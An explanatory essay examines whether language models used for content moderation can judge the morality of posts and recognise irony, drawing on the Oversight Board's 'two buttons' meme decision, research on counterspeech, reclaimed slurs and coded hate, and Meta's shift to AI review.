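# Can AI systems judge the morality of what people write, and could they appreciate irony?

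## What is being asked when a machine judges a post

Content moderation means deciding whether posts stay up, face restrictions or come down under a platform's rules. Large platforms have long split this work between paid human reviewers and programs that flag suspect posts. They are now handing much of it to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word and then trained further to follow instructions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reportedly wants AI to do more than 90% of the review of some kinds of content by the end of 2026 (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026). With scams and fake accounts, the writer's intentions are rarely in doubt once someone has spotted the trick. Other posts are harder to judge because the words may not express what the writer believes. The Oversight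 Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) says that LLMs struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

### The "two buttons" case

On 24 December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States posted a comment containing a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating man cannot decide which of two red buttons to press. The user had put a Turkish flag over the man's face and labelled the buttons "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". A "thinking face" emoji came before the picture. The Turkish government does not accept that the massacre and deportation of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire from 1915 onwards was genocide.

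The fullest account of what followed is the Oversight Board's 2021 decision, *"Two buttons" meme*. The Board is an independent body that hears appeals against the company's moderation and issues binding rulings. The comment appeared on a public page for discussing religion from a secular point of view, under an unrelated picture of a person in a niqab with the caption "Not all prisoners are behind bars". A user in Sri Lanka reported it. One moderator found that it was hate speech, while another found that it broke a separate rule against cruel and insensitive content, which covers mockery of victims. Facebook removed the comment the same day and told the commenter that it had broken the rule on cruel and insensitive content. When the commenter appealed, the company upheld the removal but changed the ground to hate speech without telling the commenter.

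Facebook objected to only one of the two buttons. Denying the Armenian genocide broke none of its rules, because its ban on denial covered only the Holocaust. But the other button called a whole people terrorists, and the hate speech policy prohibited describing an ethnic or national group as criminals. The policy allowed people to repeat hateful speech to condemn it or raise awareness of it, provided they made their intent clear. Facebook argued that this user had not, because a reader could reasonably take the sweating character to be either condemning the statements or embracing them.

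A majority of the Board read the picture as a whole. People commonly use this cartoon to expose a contradiction between two positions rather than to recommend either. With the flag in place of the face, the character who cannot choose represents the Turkish state, which on this reading claims both that the genocide never happened and that its victims deserved it. The majority also gave weight to the emoji, which people often use sarcastically, and to Turkey's official position on the events. It concluded that the user was attributing the two statements to the Turkish government in order to condemn them. Removing the comment for the sake of Armenians would therefore suppress criticism that supported them. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the comment.

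The minority agreed that Facebook should protect satire but doubted that this was satire. Nothing around the comment settled whether the user was mocking the statements or agreeing with them. In the appeal, the user mentioned "the irony of a particular historical event" and said that humour is subjective, but the minority thought the user never properly explained the joke. The minority held that satire can be ambiguous, but not about whom it attacks. It added that the statements injured the self-respect of people whose ancestors had suffered genocide, and could increase the risk of discrimination and violence against Armenians.

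The user also could not have read one of the relevant rules. Facebook had dropped an exception for humour from its hate speech policy after a civil rights audit in July 2020. It told the Board that a definition of what people find funny would not work at the scale on which it enforces its rules. It kept a narrower exception for satire, meaning content that relies on irony, exaggeration or ridicule "to expose or critique people, behaviors, or opinions", but left it out of the published standards. The majority thought that the comment could qualify under this exception too, though it based its decision on the published one. Meta (2023), as Facebook was by then called, recorded that it had restored the comment and had committed to adding the satire exception to the public text. The exception is now in Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which allows an otherwise prohibited post as satire only if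 the post satirises the offending elements, or attributes them to someone else in order to mock or criticise them.

### Four things a system might be doing

Suppose someone shows this comment to a machine and asks whether it is acceptable. The machine could apply Facebook's written rule, predict what people would say about the comment, or judge for itself whether posting it was wrong. It could also appreciate the joke, which would require not only recognising it but grasping what makes it good or poor and responding to that. The first three can all produce the same one-word answer, and appreciating the joke might too, so the answer alone is weak evidence of how the machine reached it. The two moderators, for example, both found a violation but had different violations in mind.

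A reviewer's decision under a written rule can differ from their moral judgement of a post. Facebook permitted denial of the Armenian genocide, so a reviewer who left such a statement up would have applied the policy correctly, though they might have thought the statement gravely wrong and the policy a bad one.

People also judge differently when they apply a rule than when they only report the facts it depends on. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four simple codes, for office or school dress, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three factual features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers used those answers to work out whether the item broke the code. Another group saw the code and judged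 directly whether the item broke it. There were 2,000 items per code, and 20 people judged each item in each condition. Participants who judged directly found fewer violations. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 for clothing and comments. Models trained on the factual answers reported more violations than people did in all four settings. The effect was small for comments, but the researchers had deliberately left out features that depended on a person's intent, which is what is disputed in the "two buttons" case.

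Machines have some of their most striking results in predicting how people will judge behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate behaviour was in everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, from 0 to 9. There were 555 scenarios, and each person rated 50. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since retired, to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. Three later models from 2025 beat between 96% and 98.7% of the participants. The models also made some odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 put reading in church at 2.73, where the human average was 6.43.

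Strimling and colleagues point out that the humans and the models in this experiment had different instructions. The participants gave their own ratings, while the models predicted a group's. The researchers defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is. That is plausible for belching in a lift but much less so for genocide denial, where someone whose rating differs from the average may be disagreeing with it rather than misjudging it. A system could correctly predict that readers would split over the "two buttons" comment, and even in what proportions, without taking a side.

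Someone who says "the rules allow this, most people don't mind it, and it is still wrong" may be mistaken, but the claim makes sense. So a moral judgement must be something other than a report on the rules or on majority opinion. Philosophers disagree about what it is, and about whether a machine could make one. Appreciating irony is separate from both understanding it and judging the post. The majority of the Board could reach its decision without finding the cartoon funny, and Facebook had abolished its humour exception to avoid defining what is funny. A reader might see exactly whom the cartoon mocks but find it stale because the format is overused. Another might laugh and still wish the user had not posted it.

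These abilities probably help one another. To predict reactions to ironic posts in general, a system would probably have to recognize the irony in some way. But the abilities still need to be tested separately, because a high score on one task doesn't establish the others.

### From a text to a verdict

Two kinds of machine do most of this work, and they arrive at a verdict differently.

A trained classifier is a program that uses examples to sort items into categories. To build one for hate speech, engineers collect thousands of posts that people have labelled, then adjust the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier is not given the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that it has to infer the policy from what the posts marked unsafe have in common and how they differ from the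 rest.

Take the "two buttons" comment as input. *Outing Hidden Hatred*, an account of a hate speech detector that Facebook built, describes a system that examined ten aspects of a post, including its text, its images and the comments on it. Separate language and vision models turned the words and the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the system fused these into a single representation of the post. In the simplest kind of classifier, the last step is a weighted sum. If *x* is the fused list of numbers, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the program computes

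*z* = *w* · *x* + *b*, and then score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The score is always between 0 and 1. If *z* is 2, for instance, the score is about 0.88. The classifier produces only this score. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. If a hypothetical platform deleted posts scoring above 0.95 and sent those between 0.7 and 0.95 for review, a comment scoring 0.88 would go to a human reviewer.

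The score for this comment depends on the classifier's training examples. Words such as "terrorists" and "deserved it" will resemble a lot of labelled hate speech. The flag on the sweating face can lower the score only if the training set included enough posts of this form that people had labelled harmless. The labels can also be wrong, and a classifier trained on them would learn the mistake. Facebook logged this comment as cruel and insensitive but later abandoned that ground, and the Board then found that the comment should have stayed up.

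Schroepfer (2021), in *Update on Our Progress on AI and Hate Speech Detection*, reported that automated systems had spotted 97% of the hate speech Facebook removed in the last three months of 2020 before any person flagged it. The figure includes mistaken removals, so it doesn't measure how often the removals were right. The "two buttons" comment was found through a user's report instead.

An LLM, by contrast, can take the policy as part of its input. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this use, and anyone can download and run it. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells the operator to put the written policy in one message and the post in another. The model classifies text, so for the "two buttons" comment, a person or another model would first have to describe the picture in words.

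The LLM breaks the policy and the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Many layers of calculation then revise each token's numbers based on the tokens before it, so the numbers for "terrorists" can depend on the Turkish flag and on a clause about satire several paragraphs earlier. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In this way gpt-oss-safeguard first generates reasoning about how the policy applies to the post, and then a verdict in the format the operator has asked for. The verdict may be just a 1 for a violation or 0 for none, or a label with the rule number and a short rationale. The model generates the rationale in the same way as the rest of its output. A sensible rationale helps a person check the decision, but it does not prove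 that the model reached its verdict for the reasons given.

An LLM given the rules that Facebook published in 2020 has no satire exception to apply, but the operator can add one by pasting in the present clause, without retraining the model. The operator can also supply any other rule. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum might use the model to find posts about cheating, and a review site to find fake reviews. The model's answer is correct or incorrect relative to that policy, whether or not the policy is a good one. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than the LLM, and that its own teams use small, fast classifiers to choose which content the slower model examines.

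The distinction between following a rule and predicting people is less clear in these systems than in theory. OpenAI began training the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. Meta uses a similar comparison for testing. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before it lets the system enforce anything. Agreement with experts is reasonable to want from a moderator, and it is evidence that the system can apply the policy as experts do, or at least predict their decisions. It bears only indirectly on whether the system has made a moral judgement, and hardly at all on whether it appreciates a joke.

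### Why the moral question waits for the ironic one

If the user believed the words on the buttons, the comment denies a genocide and slanders its victims, and anyone who condemns the comment is right to condemn the user. But if the majority of the Board was right, the user was imitating the Turkish government's position, and condemning the user means condemning someone who shares one's objection to it. The picture is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell who or what deserves condemnation without first working out which view the user endorses. Verbal irony ordinarily poses this problem, because the speaker says something while showing that he or she does not hold the view the words express.

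Meta's policy has the same dependence. It allows people to repeat hateful speech to condemn it if their intention is clear, but Meta reserves the right to remove the post if it is not. The Board's minority accepted this risk to writers and would have required the user to state their intent explicitly. The majority replied that satire loses its effect if people must announce it. That seems right, and it means that the reviewer, whether a person or a machine, has to interpret the post.

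Knowing what the author believes is not always enough to judge a post, because a sentence can hurt someone even if its author was only imitating it. The minority's concern for the descendants of the victims has some force even if the user meant well. The majority conceded that some readers might misunderstand the meme, but saw no added risk of discrimination or violence.

Interpreting a post can also depend on moral judgment. Academics, comedians and satirical publications consulted by Meta about a framework for judging satire said that intent is key but hard to assess, that a joke's target is often a sign of the intent, and that true satire does not "punch down". A reviewer who follows this advice needs some view of who is powerful and who is vulnerable before deciding whether a post is satire. The Board split over whether the user was attacking a government or a persecuted people in the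 "two buttons" comment.

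## How context changes what a post means

Members of the Oversight Board saw the same words and picture in the "two buttons" comment, but they disagreed about how much the circumstances revealed about the user's own view. The context of a statement is everything beyond its words that helps determine what the writer is doing with them. On a social platform, it includes the surrounding text, the writer's identity and history, the audience, the events the writer refers to, and the conventions of the community.

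Context can change the meaning of a short comment such as "Send them all back". Someone who writes it under a news story about faulty kettles is calling for a product recall, while someone who writes it under a story about refugees is calling for mass deportation. If the writer is a refugee who has campaigned for asylum rights for years, they are probably bitterly imitating someone else. A friend who knows the writer's views will recognise the imitation, but a refugee family who receive the comment from a stranger may well take it as a threat. If a minister used the same words in a speech that morning, the writer may be alluding to the speech. On forums where people type "/s" after a sarcastic remark, regulars will understand "Send them all back /s" as mockery, while a newcomer may think the "/s" is a typing error.

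Little of this context normally reaches the system that judges the post. Researchers usually test moderation systems on one post at a time. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) left out every case that depended on a conversation or a social setting. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gave models the text and images of each post, but not the surrounding thread or linked pages. Platforms have more information and sometimes use it. Meta says, for example, that its AI examines profile details and posting patterns to catch people who impersonate public figures. But a platform seldom knows whether a writer belongs to the group that a slur insults, and many users would not want it to know.

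An LLM can also draw on its training data, which cover many past events and a lot of slang. It may connect a phrase with a famous speech without help. It can't do this for a speech from this morning unless someone adds the news to its prompt or lets it search.

Information about the speaker can also cause a system to misjudge a post. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added markers of the speaker's ethnicity to posts and found that some verdicts on whether a post was hateful flipped. Verdicts flipped more often for some ethnicities than for others, and less often with larger models. Some flips could be correct, since the speaker's ethnicity affects whether a slur is an insult, but for most posts it should make no difference.

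### Five kinds of difficult post

People often repeat abuse to report it. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who writes that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas", while someone who writes that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, apply this distinction to harmful language online. Suppose a woman posts only "Go back to your own country". If a stranger shouted this at her on a bus and she is telling her friends about it, she is mentioning the abuse, but the post alone doesn't show whose words they are. Quotation marks would help, but people often leave them out in informal writing.

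Counterspeech is what users write to oppose other people's harmful posts. One reply in the data that Gligorić and colleagues used reads, "What do you mean by being forced fed?" It answers a complaint that schools are force-feeding children Islam. Without seeing that complaint, a reader can't tell which side the reply's writer is on. Other counterspeech is clear without context. Another writer in the same data traces the charge that "Jews are born greedy" to medieval stereotypes, and that writer's position is plain even though the sentence contains the slander word for word.

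Members of a group sometimes adopt a slur against them as a term of pride or affection, which linguists call reclamation. "Happy birthday to my favourite [slur]" is probably affectionate if the writer and the friend both belong to the group, and probably an insult if a hostile colleague wrote it. To tell the difference, a reader needs to know the writer's relation to the group and to the person addressed. The word can still hurt when outsiders use it, so a platform can't solve the problem by taking it off a list of banned terms.

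Coded hatred looks harmless to outsiders. Neo-Nazis use the number 88 for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. "See you all on Saturday, 88" could come from an extremist writing to other extremists, or from a footballer who signs messages with a shirt number. A moderator has to know which convention the group follows to judge the message. Hatred can also be implied without a code. HateCheck includes the statement that a group "belong in a zoo", which contains no slur or swear word, but any competent reader can work out that it means the people are animals.

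To tell whether a post is satire, a reader usually needs to know what the writer believes. "At last, a minister brave enough to blame the floods on foreigners" is mockery if a satirical account posted it, but may be sincere praise if one of the minister's supporters did. The account's earlier posts would often show which it is.

### Missing information and misreading

Moderation errors on such posts have two causes. Sometimes the input lacks a fact needed to judge the post, and a careful person with the same input would also have to guess. For example, nobody can reliably judge "Go back to your own country" with nothing before or after it. In other cases the input is sufficient and the system misreads it, as when it flags the sentence about medieval stereotypes.

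Researchers can find out which kind of error has occurred by giving people exactly what the system received. If the people agree with one another but the system disagrees with them, it has probably misread the post. If the people are divided, the input may not contain enough information, though they may also be applying different standards.

Misreading and missing information also need different remedies. A better model can reduce misreading, but it can't recover a fact that nobody has given it. For that, it needs the thread, the author's history or an answer from the author. If none of these is available, it makes sense to pass the post to someone who can find out more. Tests of moderation systems usually don't allow this, because the system has to label each post either a violation or harmless.

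### How a policy-based moderator uses context

A classifier trained on labelled posts can use a piece of context only if its engineers include it in the input and supply examples that show how it matters. To teach the classifier about reclaimed slurs, they might need thousands of posts, each paired with the writer's group. An LLM moderator can use the same fact from an ordinary sentence in its prompt, such as "The writer is a gay man addressing a friend".

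The policy in the same prompt can be long. Majumdar and colleagues count about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and more than 26,000 in Meta's. They divide a policy into labels, which define the prohibited kinds of content; a rationale, which sets out the principles behind the rules; and details, which give each rule's scope and exceptions. The operator can also add context or past decisions to the prompt, and the model processes all of it together before it generates a verdict.

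Some systems produce a probability instead of a written answer. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, takes a policy and a post and compares two possible next tokens, "Yes" for a violation and "No" for none. If *a* is the model's raw score for "Yes" and *b* its raw score for "No", the probability of a violation is

*P* = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. On average, the model's probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses of slurs and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. If the threshold for a violation is 0.5, falls of that size would take a reclaimed use from 0.60 to 0.47 and a derogatory use from 0.55 to 0.49, so both would stay up. Chance and Chang conclude that the amendment made the model more lenient without making it better at telling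 the two uses apart. The larger fall for reclaimed uses may reflect some ability to tell them apart, but not enough to rely on.

Exceptions strongly affect policy-based moderation. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the labels, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the details roughly halved the flagging rates. Even then, the models appeared to rely on a small part of the policy. When the researchers asked for excerpts to justify the verdicts, Google's Gemma 4 never cited about half of the 177 rules. Such citations are only indirect evidence of which rules affected the verdict.

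The wording of the policy can also cause errors. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), small changes in how an operator phrases or presents a policy can change the verdict on the same post. *Case as Judge* proposes comparing each new post with past cases instead, and deciding by a vote among those that are similar enough. The operator can then change the policy by relabelling the cases. Majumdar and colleagues tried a related approach, giving models past decisions instead of detailed rules. With typical examples of each violation, the best model did about as well as with the full written policy. But when the examples were the past violations most similar to the post under review, models flagged too many posts, perhaps because a harmless post looks worse beside violations it resembles.

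*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects more broadly to relying on a written policy alone. It argues that moderation also requires deliberation, appeals and the interpretation of a community's wider values, and that AI "can only look backward". The last point seems too strong as a claim about what a model can process, since an operator can describe a new convention in the prompt on the day it appears. But somebody still has to notice the convention and decide what the community should permit.

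### Early tests of quotation, counterspeech and slurs

HateCheck tests which kinds of post hate speech detectors misclassify, rather than how they score overall. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 people at organisations that work on online hate, then wrote short cases to test 29 separate abilities. They paired hateful statements with harmless ones that used similar words. Five trained annotators judged every case, and the researchers kept the 3,728 on which at least four agreed with the intended label. They excluded humour because whether a joke is hateful depends too heavily on people's values.

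They tested four systems. Two were versions of BERT, an earlier language model, trained on labelled hate speech. The other two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from the company Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly.

| Type of post | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
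| Explicit hatred ("I hate [group]") | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implied hatred ("[group] belong in a zoo") | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Counterspeech that quotes hatred | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counterspeech that refers to hatred without quoting it | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

Perspective caught nearly all the explicit hatred but also flagged about 84% of the posts that quoted hatred to denounce it. SiftNinja did better on such counterspeech only because it let almost everything through, including open hatred. People had no trouble with these posts, so the systems misread them. They appear to have reacted to words such as "scum" without taking account of how they were used in the sentence.

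*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but dropped those for reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalents in most of the languages. A moderator can't learn the conventions for a slur in one language and translate them into another.

Four years after HateCheck, Gligorić and colleagues tested whether LLMs could tell use from mention. They took pairs of posts in which one made a hateful or false claim and the other opposed it, often in some of the same words. GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When the researchers asked directly whether a post was hateful, GPT-4 wrongly flagged only about 9% of the counterspeech but missed 20% of the real hate speech.

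GPT-4 was more likely to wrongly flag counterspeech when it had mistaken mention for use. Across both subjects, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the counterspeech in which it had made that mistake, and 4.5% of the rest. It was also more likely to flag counterspeech about Jews (12%) than about women (1%), which suggests that the name of the group alone affected the verdict. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't, even though quotation marks ought to make a mention easier to recognise. Gligorić and colleagues had expected something like this, since people tend to quote verbatim when the language is especially severe.

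The researchers then added a definition of the distinction, worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step to the prompt. The share of counterspeech wrongly flagged as hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and the share wrongly flagged as misinformation fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. GPT-4 caught slightly less of the real hate speech, 77.6% instead of 80%. The posts were the same, so GPT-4 evidently already had enough information to judge most of them correctly but needed help using it. The researchers didn't ask people to classify the same posts, so the results don't show how many of the remaining errors a person would have avoided.

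### Recent tests of LLM moderators

The Bluesky test by Majumdar and colleagues is closer to the daily work of a platform. Two of the researchers labelled 4,000 real posts under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. They then compared several models with the system that Bluesky actually uses, which combines software with human moderators. They measured precision, the share of flagged posts that really broke the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged. The F1 score combines them:

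F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the violations (its recall), and 55% of the posts it flagged were violations (its precision), for an F1 score of 0.60. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 0.41. Bluesky's own system had an F1 of 0.22, because it flagged no posts wrongly in this sample but found only 12% of the violations. Only 2.7% of the posts broke the rules, so these scores depend on fewer than 30 violations. Six of the nine labels that Bluesky mainly uses concern matters such as pornography, gore and self-harm, where the writer's attitude seldom decides whether the label applies.

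The models and the human labellers in this test were given the same material, so missing context can't explain why they disagreed. But missing context can make a label wrong without anyone noticing. A reply that looks rude by itself might be a joke between friends, and if the labeller and the model both call it rude, the test counts the model as correct. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that a label such as "rude" may depend on the rest of the conversation.

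For reclaimed slurs, the most detailed recent evidence comes from Chance and Chang. They used 300 posts, divided equally among an anti-Black slur, an anti-gay slur and a sexist one. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The researchers tested eight LLM systems, four of them built for moderation, along with Perspective as an older point of comparison. They measured agreement with the community's majority label by Cohen's kappa:

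κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *c* the rate that chance would produce. If a system agreed with the community on 60% of posts and chance alone would give 50%, kappa would be 0.2. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the anti-Black slur, almost every system scored below zero, and the best reached only 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The definitions raised the F1 scores of four systems and lowered those of two. They had a clearer effect on the explanations, in which the models repeated words from the definitions whichever verdict they gave. "Reclamatory", which appeared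 only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in their reasons for calling a use of the anti-Black slur derogatory.

Not all of these poor results measure misreading. The community members answered a question that began "Suppose the author is in-group". Chance and Chang describe their basic prompt as a task definition with no surrounding context. If that prompt didn't ask the models to suppose the same thing, the people had a crucial fact that the models lacked. Two of the moderation systems, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, from the research institute AI2, could report only whether a text was harmful, and the researchers counted every report of harm as a verdict of "derogatory". WildGuard's makers designed it to check requests to chatbots. It flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, which suggests that it was unsuited to this task. The LLMs in the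 audit date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Different systems often disagree about the same post. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including general LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek as well as dedicated moderation tools. According to *Divergence in AI Models’ Hate Speech Detection Revealed in New Study*, an article on the university news site TUN, the test used 1.3 million artificial sentences covering 125 groups. Some of the sentences put a slur into a compliment, as in "All [slur] are great people". The Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated the slur as harmful despite the compliment, while other systems gave more weight to the sentence's overall sentiment. Neither approach is obviously a misreading, because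 a sentence with no author doesn't reveal whether the slur is friendly, and the systems relied on different assumptions about that.

*Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article that appears in the Dominican Republic Post, describes how the severity scores in this study differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's tool often scored sentences close to 1 whatever the target group, while OpenAI's moderation tool sometimes gave less than half the score that other systems did. Different scores can still lead to the same verdicts, since a platform can set a lower threshold for a tool that scores low. But if a platform switched tools and kept its old threshold, it could start removing posts it had always allowed, even though its policy hadn't changed.

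A shared policy seems to reduce the disagreement. Majumdar and colleagues gave all their models the same rules, and Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, usually chose the same label. When they disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 tended to cite the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases and agreed with each other on the better decision in only 40% of them. Even under a detailed policy, then, some posts have more than one reasonable label.

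### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for moderation over the next few years, deploying each one once it consistently outperformed existing methods. The company would rely less on outside contractors, but its own experts would still make the most complex decisions. Hutchinson (2026), citing the news site Axios, reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June.

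Meta's early results, published in March, mostly concern deception. Its AI systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught, and cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They also found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta says that the systems can adapt to cultural nuance, code words, emoji meanings and slang. But its example of nuance is a fake sports shop that the AI recognised by its use of a real logo, low prices and suspicious web address. Detecting such scams is useful, but it is very different from recognising counterspeech or satire.

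In November, Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favourable account, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said that the AI often failed to grasp nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Some of the remaining teams had half or two-thirds of their former staff. Meta rejected the criticism, saying that in its latest tests the systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations.

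Meta's 13% is a relative figure, and Meta gives no error rate. If human reviewers make 100 mistakes, the AI makes 87 on the same number of decisions, but Meta doesn't say whether that number is closer to 1,000 or 100,000. The 13% is also an average, so the AI could still do worse than human reviewers on the hardest posts. Suppose 90 of the 100 human mistakes concern scams and 10 concern satire. An AI that made 70 mistakes on scams and 17 on satire would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 70% more on satire. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with Meta's statement.

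Meta may still measure mistakes against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers. If so, and if those reviewers see only the post, they and the AI will sometimes lack the same fact, and an error they share will count as a correct decision. Comparing their decisions with the AI's can therefore reveal misreadings, but not most of the errors caused by missing information.

According to the Al Jazeera article, Meta removed 1.3 million hateful posts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 5.8 million a year earlier, after it had shifted from searching for hate speech to relying more on users' reports. A system can get better at recognising violations and still remove fewer of them if the company has it examine fewer posts, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that Meta now removes more hateful posts.

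The employees' statements have the opposite weakness, because they describe particular failures and working conditions but give no rates. People whose colleagues have lost their jobs to a new system may also be biased against it. But the employees see live cases, including appeals, that a test before deployment may not cover. Both accounts could be true if the AI is better on most routine violations and worse on the small share of posts that require knowledge of a language or a local dispute.

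The difference could be greatest outside English. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. But the company's statement on mistakes gives no results by language, so it doesn't show how accurate the systems are in each one. APC, an association that campaigns on digital rights, warns in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that communities in the global South will suffer most from cuts to the teams that handle hate speech and incitement, because Meta's past failures there have led to violence offline.

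The Oversight Board has taken a position between Meta and its critics. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, a response to the March announcement, the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) called the plans promising and asked Meta to publish its test results, so that outsiders could see how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. In October the Board began research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. It lists several possible benefits of LLM moderation: fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users, enforcement on a scale that classifiers and people can't match, less psychological harm to reviewers, and better moderation in languages with little training data. The risks it lists include trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, as well as bias, invented facts and unreliable performance in a crisis.

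The Board says its analysis will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system, which should let it examine evidence other researchers can't obtain. It has also asked for public comments on when a system should pass a post to a person and how appeals should work. Appeals are especially important when the moderator lacks information, because the author can supply it. Meta says users can still appeal. One employee said even people with contacts inside the company now find it very difficult to reach someone who can help with a highly nuanced case.

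## What counts as a correct verdict when readers disagree

To measure a moderator's accuracy, someone first has to decide which verdicts are correct. Researchers usually ask several people to label each post and treat the most common label as the right one. This works well when nearly everyone agrees, but readers of hostile or ironic posts often don't. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports that labellers disagreed on 69% of the posts in one collection of possible hate speech and on 46% in a collection of possible abuse.

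A company that calls its moderation "reliable" could therefore mean several things. Its system might give the same verdict whenever it sees the same post. Its verdicts might match those of most readers, or those of a particular community, such as the people a slur insults. On irony, they might match what the writer intended. Or they might be correct. A system can meet one of these standards and fail the others. If it removed the "two buttons" comment every time, it would be consistent, and most readers might agree with it, but it would still contradict the user's own account of the joke, and removing the comment could still be a mistake.

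### One post, three answer keys

Suppose ten readers must each label the "two buttons" comment either harmful or ironic. A post can be both, but tests often force choices like this. Six readers choose "harmful" and four choose "ironic". Five of the ten are regulars on the page who know the cartoon, and four of those five choose "ironic". The other five have never seen the cartoon, and all of them choose "harmful".

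Suppose model A gives a probability of 0.90 that the comment is harmful, and model B gives 0.45, so model B's verdict is "ironic".

| Answer key | Correct answer | Model A: "harmful" (0.90) | Model B: "ironic" (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Harmful | Correct | Wrong |
| Probability label | 0.60 harmful | Off by 0.30 | Off by 0.15 |
| Label for regulars | Ironic | Wrong | Correct |
| Label for newcomers | Harmful | Correct | Wrong |

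With a majority label, a vote of six to four counts the same as ten to none. A probability label, which researchers also call a soft label, preserves the split. Model B comes closer to that split, even though its answer is wrong under the majority label. With a separate label for each group, each model is right about one group of readers and wrong about the other. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a research contest on such disagreements, with irony and sarcasm data that keep every person's label.

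A small panel may also fail to find the majority view. If 60% of all readers would call the post harmful, a majority of five readers chosen at random would still call it ironic about 32% of the time. Researchers have often accepted the majority label anyway, partly because it is hard to improve on. Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017), in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, tested more sophisticated ways of combining labels from untrained workers and found that they did no better than the majority label.

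### Agreement among people and among models

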